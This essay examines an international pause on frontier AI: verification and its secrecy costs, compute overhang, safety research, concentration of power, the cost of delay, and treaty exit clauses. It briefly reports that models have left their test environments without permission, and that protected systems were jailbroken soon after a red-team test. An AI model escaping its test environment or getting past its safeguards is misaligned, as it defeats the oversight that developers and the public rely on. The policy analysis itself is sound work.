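The formula uses logarithms because each year's improvement multiplies the one before. A project with a tenth of the compute has to wait until methods are ten times as efficient, and one with a hundredth has to wait only twice as long.

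In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. In a December 2025 estimate, it fell about sixfold a year, which is slightly faster than halving every five months.

| How fast compute needs fall | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a hundredth |
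|---|---|---|
| Halve every 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
| Halve every 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Halve every 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| Sixfold each year | 15 months | 31 months |

Fithian thinks GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips to train. A tenth of that is about 10,000 chips, close to the smallest site that satellites can find reliably. A hundredth is about 1,000, which they would probably miss. At the two central estimates, a site with 10,000 similar chips could train a model like Astra 15 to 27 months into a pause, and a site with 1,000 could do it after 31 to 53 months. If inspectors learned to find sites a tenth as large, the pause could last another 15 to 27 months before a hidden site could match the old frontier. A two-year pause looks fairly safe against a 1,000-chip site, but a ten-year pause doesn't look safe against a site of either size.

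The table probably overstates the hidden project's speed, because methods would improve more slowly during a pause, when most researchers would lose their chips and funding. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls this figure speculative.

Progress would probably slow by less than the cut in research effort, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. If the speed of progress varies with the square root of effort, cutting effort to 10% of its former level would extend the 27 months to seven years, and cutting it to 1% would extend them to 22 years. The square root is only an assumption, although *Agreements Have a Clock* makes a similar assumption about compute. A large secret programme, or AI that can do research by itself, could keep progress much closer to its former speed.

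Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so a small project might not get the full benefit. For these reasons, using the table to set the length of a treaty would be a mistake. The table is more useful for deciding how often governments should lower the cap and how small a site inspectors must be able to find.

### When more checking exposes more secrets

Even if inspectors had every tool in the earlier table, governments might refuse to let them in. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, argues that improving one part of an AI inspection system can make another part worse. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it.

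To check that a training run stayed within its declared size, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work, so the inspected government would hand over less information. The inspectors would then have more doubts, which opponents of the agreement at home could use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks would make the other side more afraid of spying, and it would share even less.

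Better analysis of monitoring data wouldn't necessarily make limits on AI easier to check. A program good at spotting a forbidden training run in a stream of data is also good at working out a laboratory's schedule from it. The other side could keep the data and learn more from it years later with better AI. A government that expected this would share even less.

Limits are harder to check where permitted and forbidden work look alike. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the mix of civilian and military uses affects arms control, and Daley borrows its comparison of missiles and biology. A missile silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from other industry, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. A large AI data centre is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can be used for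 many kinds of work.

Daley's argument is convincing about the direction of each effect but gives no numbers, so it doesn't show that the cycle would prevent an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted very intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty, though fear of spying had helped to defeat a full test ban in 1963, when they disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections. Secrets would also add to monitoring costs, which already limit how long a pause can last, according to *Agreements Have a Clock*.

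#### Revealing less

One reply is to design checks that reveal one fact and almost nothing else. For example, a trusted data centre could rerun part of a training job and report only whether it matched the declaration. Daley wants every agreement to specify what its instruments can reveal, require leak tests, and let the inspected country see what the inspectors collected. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks. Nobody has shown that this would work across a whole system against a hostile intelligence service, and Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

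A simpler rule would also expose less information to inspectors. In Daley's example, inspectors have to tell large training runs from small ones in data centres that do both. If an agreement banned all training in certain buildings, inspectors could limit the connections between chips and would not need to know what any job was for. However, a simpler rule stops more harmless work. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that visitors have fewer secrets to see.

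#### Settling for a warning

Daley's other suggestion is to replace a cap with advance notice. Each country could keep developing AI but would agree to tell the other before starting a very large training run. Such a deal is easier to accept because neither side has to stop anything, and it would reduce the danger of a panicked response to a surprise.

A warning system is a poor substitute for a pause, because a country that learned of a rival's large training run might start its own. Daley also says that such a system makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A leader that thinks it is about to gain a decisive advantage has no reason to announce its plans, so a warning is least likely in the situation people fear most. The system could still be a useful first step, since both countries would gain experience with the instruments that a cap would need.

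#### Accepting some doubt

Governments could also decide to live with more uncertainty. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, advise people working on AI against planning around the worst case. They say the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political, though technology also set limits. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* makes a similar point about New START. The treaty's inspectors saw only a selected part of each arsenal, and the system depended on decades of negotiation and trust-building.

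This advice is sensible for most treaties but harder to follow for superintelligence, because one hidden training run might matter far more than a few hidden warheads. How much doubt a government should accept therefore depends on how decisive it thinks a secret lead would be, and inspectors can't determine that.

### What exists now

The United States and China have no system for checking each other's AI development. The channel they discussed for reporting serious AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November 2026, according to VOA. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, so Washington may not have the information it would need to share. The main US agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared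 with almost $90 million for the British one. China has stricter rules but divides the work among several ministries and has no specialised central agency for AI safety.

American companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will monitor the safety of models, which is different from proving to a foreign government that no training is taking place. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies.

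Scientists can work on ways to check AI limits before there is a treaty. An international group of experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the system for monitoring the nuclear test ban. Chinese and Western researchers have made a start on similar work for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries. Daley wants AI companies, chipmakers and government agencies to begin joint tests in short cycles, because methods that took 20 years to agree on would come far too late for the models they were meant to check.

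## What harm could a pause do even if everyone kept to it?

A pause could do harm even if every country able to build frontier AI agreed to it and obeyed it. Objections about cheating and shifts of power would no longer apply, since nobody would gain on a rival. But chips would pile up, safety researchers would have no new models to study, somebody would have to decide who may build AI again, and people would wait longer for any benefits of advanced AI. How much harm the pause did would also depend heavily on how it ended.

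### Overhang

Overhang is the compute and methods that pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, one critic pointed out that most proposals would limit training but not hardware. Chips had been doubling in performance per dollar every two and a half years, so after ten years the same money would buy 16 times as much computing. Companies also buy more chips every year, so total computing power grows much faster. In Gan's model of a single AI developer, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute doubles every six months, so it grows 16-fold in two years.

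In Gan's model, a developer working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The table shows a rough calculation, using his equations, for a two-year halt at the start of those 18 months.

| Rule | Length of the climb | Top-expert AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months | Month 18 |
| Two-year halt to training, chips keep growing | 6.5 months | Month 30.5 |
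| Two-year halt to training, stock of chips held constant | 18 months | Month 42 |

If only training stops, a two-year pause delays top-expert AI by about one year, and 18 months of progress then happens in six and a half months. If the stock of chips also stops growing, the delay is the full two years, and progress afterwards is no faster than it would have been without a pause. This is another strong reason to cap chip production as well as training runs, as the hardwired pause would. The calculation assumes that researchers don't find better methods during the pause. They still could under a cap on chips, and better methods would speed up progress afterwards under either rule.

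It is less clear how much danger a faster climb adds. The 2023 critic thought almost all the risk of losing control came from sudden jumps, because engineers would have too little time to find and fix faults in one generation of AI before the next. Carlsmith also worries that society would not have adapted to the progress that built up. Gan's model leaves out these dangers. It assumes that some of the danger depends on how far capability advances and the rest on how many months people live with a dangerous AI model, which makes a quick climb slightly safer than a slow one. Critics of a pause would reject that assumption.

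Even so, the world would reach each level of capability later than without a pause, and with more safety research done. Overhang would make a pause backfire only if the extra speed added more risk than that research removed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, where compute also keeps growing during the pause, a shared halt of 36 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to about 2%. If the climb at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the same halt would cut the chance from 87% to 10%. Overhang looks like a bigger problem for a long pause that does little to advance safety research.

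Advocates reply that a sensible government would lift a pause gradually, but this could take years. Suppose companies have 16 times as much compute after two years as when the pause began, and regulators then let the cap on training double every three months. If companies keep adding chips at the same pace, the cap would need two more years to catch up.

Spare compute can also be useful. After a one-year halt, Gan's developer could repeat its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the difference for safety research. This works only if the law requires developers to keep to the old pace, because they would have a commercial incentive to exceed it.

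### Does safety research need stronger models?

The same 2023 critic argued that a pause would damage the safety research it was meant to help. Engineers make a system safe by testing it, finding faults and correcting them. A pause would have confined researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which he thought were already about as well aligned as they could be. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no capable models and worked on theory and toy experiments. In his view, very little of that work proved useful.

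His argument was much stronger in 2023 than it is now. Several companies have since reported models leaving their test environments without permission, so researchers have plenty of real misbehaviour to study in existing models. Dario Amodei, whom Gan cites, thinks that researchers who use current models get much more safety work done than they could a few years ago. Amodei sells those models, but it would be surprising if they didn't help. The years before 2020 are also a poor guide to how research would go during a pause, because researchers would keep the models they already have.

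The critic still has a point about long pauses. Nobody knows whether a method that controls today's models would control one smarter than the people testing it. If the worst faults appear only in stronger systems, researchers will learn less from existing models with each year of the pause.

Gan asks whether a developer could keep the risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month without finishing more than 12 months late. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the halvings take about 17 of the 30 months the developer has for everything. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both limits.

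One response is to pause later, when there are better models to study. Research may then achieve more per month, but the world would first have to get through the earlier stages with less protection. Carlsmith prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, rather than at a single moment, so that researchers could study one generation before developers built the next. He also wants AI to do much of the safety research, since human researchers are scarce and slow. A pause would therefore have to reserve compute and capable models for this research. A rule that sent all compute to customers would leave none for it.

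Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book calling for a global ban, would use the time differently. They doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to solve the problem, so they would augment human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to biological brains. The research wouldn't require stronger AI models in the meantime, but a pause of that length would make overhang and delay much more serious.

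### Who decides what may be built?

A country can regulate its own AI companies without giving the regulator any AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Similarly, an AI company could submit confidential evidence that its next model was safe, and officials with no stake in the race could approve or reject the model.

Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rival countries. To judge whether an American model was safe, an international body might need to know how engineers had built it. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, or might be working secretly for China, American officials would assume that the methods would leak. Chinese officials would have the same fear about their own country's models.

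The two governments could share all their methods, but that would erase the leading country's lead in methods, and its security officials would probably refuse. They could merge their work into one project, or one country could become powerful enough to impose limits on everyone else. The merged project or dominant country would then control the most capable AI and decide whether anyone else could build it. This concentration of power is Carlsmith's main worry about restraint doing more harm than good.

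There is no direct evidence on how likely a body enforcing a pause would be to become tyrannical, because no such body exists. The nearest precedents are mixed. The Soviet Union refused the very powerful authority that American planners proposed in 1946. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear plants without running them and hasn't become a tyranny. But it mostly checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material, and it doesn't have to decide whether a new and poorly understood invention is safe.

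Advocates of a pause also reply that even without one, AI could concentrate power in whichever company or government develops advanced systems first, and that a pause would give legislatures and courts time to prepare. I expect they are right about a short pause that only stops training, since inspectors could enforce it without learning how anyone's models work. The danger of concentrated power grows if the body enforcing the pause must also approve new models, or if it polices research as well as chips.

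Carlsmith mentions three safeguards, which are dividing oversight among several independent bodies, adding sunset clauses to make powers expire, and requiring transparency. Each is sensible but has a drawback. Dividing oversight would let more people see secret methods. A sunset clause may end the limits before the models are safe, and explaining why a model was approved could reveal how to build it. He also thinks AI might help verify and evaluate models, though both countries would first have to trust it.

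### What delay costs people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

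His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

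(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

A pause is a delay, so the 97% figure doesn't apply to it. When Bostrom assumes that risk falls as safety research progresses, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. He suggests moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. That would avoid the problem of having only weak models for safety research, but the most dangerous systems would already exist during the pause.

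In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader predicted that people would cite its calculation to argue for acceleration, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a complicated question and doesn't endorse this perspective all things considered. That is fair, but a legislator who hears only about the 97% figure will be badly misled.

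#### A test for one more year

Carlsmith considers another year of waiting worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk from other dangers during that year. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. Depending on whose survival counts, waiting therefore has to lower the AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year.

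The table works this out for two made-up cases. It shows the chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival of superintelligence.

| AI risk now, and after a year's wait | Build now | Wait: average person | Wait: civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling to 18% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 81.9% |
| 5%, falling to 4.5% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 95.4% |

In the first case, waiting is better for both the average person and civilisation. In the second, going ahead is slightly better for the average person, but waiting is still better for civilisation. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations and thinks the test supports at least a few years of delay, though he is less confident about a delay of decades. His reason is that early safety research should easily achieve reductions of this size.

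Bostrom uses a yearly risk of death of 2.5%, based on the average person having 40 years left. With that figure, waiting in the first case gives a survival chance just under 80%, so waiting becomes the worse choice. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high. He is surely right for a delay of a year or two, since 0.75% of people would actually die each year. Over several decades, though, the people alive today would grow old, and 0.75% would become too low. The risk also varies widely between people. A patient with a 10% chance of dying this year would have only a 74% chance of survival in the first case if developers waited, and would be right to oppose the delay on selfish grounds.

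The test makes other assumptions:

- A safe superintelligence would remove all the other dangers. If it removed only some of them, waiting would cost less.
- The other dangers stay constant. If existing AI helped more people make biological weapons, waiting would cost more. If it helped doctors cure diseases during the pause, waiting would cost less.
- Governments can start and stop the pause at the right moment, and it has no side effects apart from delay.

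The last assumption is the least realistic, because each of the other harms in a pause is a side effect.

People would also lose some of the AI services they use now if developers moved chips from customers to safety research. Gan estimates this loss for plans in which developers do safety research first and then resume development. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the plan with the smallest loss begins with seven and a half months of research, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years. Under a more cautious plan, meant to work even if the research is much less productive, customers lose 13% over five years and receive nothing for the first two, which voters seem very unlikely to accept.

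### How would the pause end?

Finke examined the exit terms of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets conditions for ending once its aim is achieved. Most set a fixed term or rules for how a country may leave. A biological weapons treaty doesn't need conditions for ending, because nobody hopes to build the weapons safely later. Most advocates of an AI pause do hope to resume development, so a pause agreement has more need of them.

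He rates the possible conditions for ending a pause on how well each tracks the real danger, how easily everyone can tell it has been met, how much freedom it leaves governments, and how well it has worked before.

| Ending | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Freedom for governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
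| Expert consensus or research milestones | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal on notice after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

A pause with a fixed term is simple, but it would end on the set date whether or not AI had become safe. Companies that expected it to lapse could spend the last year preparing to speed up development as soon as it ended. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until at least the end of 1936, when any member could end it by giving two years' notice in advance. Japan gave notice in 1934, the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the great powers went back to building larger ships.

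A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might not accept its verdict, because they may weigh unemployment against extinction differently or be willing to take more risk. They would also fight over who sat on the council.

Research milestones leave less to the experts' judgment, but it's hard to choose good ones. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. Nobody succeeded on all ten test questions, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the system to the public. If a treaty had used the first test as its milestone, governments would have lifted the pause too early.

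#### How a temporary pause becomes permanent

Milestones can also be too strict. Some advocates want a mathematical proof of safety, or near-unanimity among scientists, before development resumes. Many AI developers think such proofs are out of reach. Under Carlsmith's test, waiting does more harm than good, even for civilisation, once another year of research lowers the AI risk by less than about 0.1 percentage points. A pause that required proof could continue for decades past that point.

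A treaty that doesn't say how the pause ends can have a similar effect. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty with no exit clause usually ends only if every member consents, so a single country that was falling behind could keep the pause in place for everyone. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the 32 members of NATO. If each of the 33 countries had an independent 95% chance of agreeing to lift the pause, there would be only an 18% chance that all of them agreed.

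Reversing the default creates the opposite problem. If the pause lapsed unless all 33 governments agreed to renew it, and each was 95% likely to agree, it would have only an 18% chance of being renewed. The governments are equally cooperative in both cases, so whether they get a permanent ban or a new race depends on how the rule is worded.

#### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a five-year pause. During that time, members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for loosening the limits, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. Members would have to approve the conditions, so that the organisation couldn't impose terms that were too strict or too lax. If they hadn't agreed after five years, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. He adds that they could let a smaller group of countries decide if unanimity looked too unlikely.

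This is a reasonable compromise, since nobody could write good conditions today and five years of research under a pause would help. Finke assumes a limit on training compute and wants to raise it in steps once there are agreed conditions. But if the talks failed, ending the agreement would remove the limit all at once, and chips could have piled up throughout the pause. If compute kept doubling every six months, Gan's 18-month climb would take about one month after five years. A safer default would be to raise the limit on a fixed schedule whenever members couldn't agree.

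Finke would also let a country leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The event he has in mind is a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to train a model at the limit and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members might still be bound when the outsider began training. About 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods, so four months is fairly short. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. It would also be unnecessary if members could reliably stop outsiders from getting the chips.

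The clause would also let the United States or China restart the race legally. That would be less dangerous than a secret advance, because the other side would get a warning. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower needs just under six months to catch up after two years of a shared pause. If the follower gave four months' notice first, the leader would have almost ten months to respond. But the leader would probably give notice on the same day, and both countries could spend the four months getting their chips ready.
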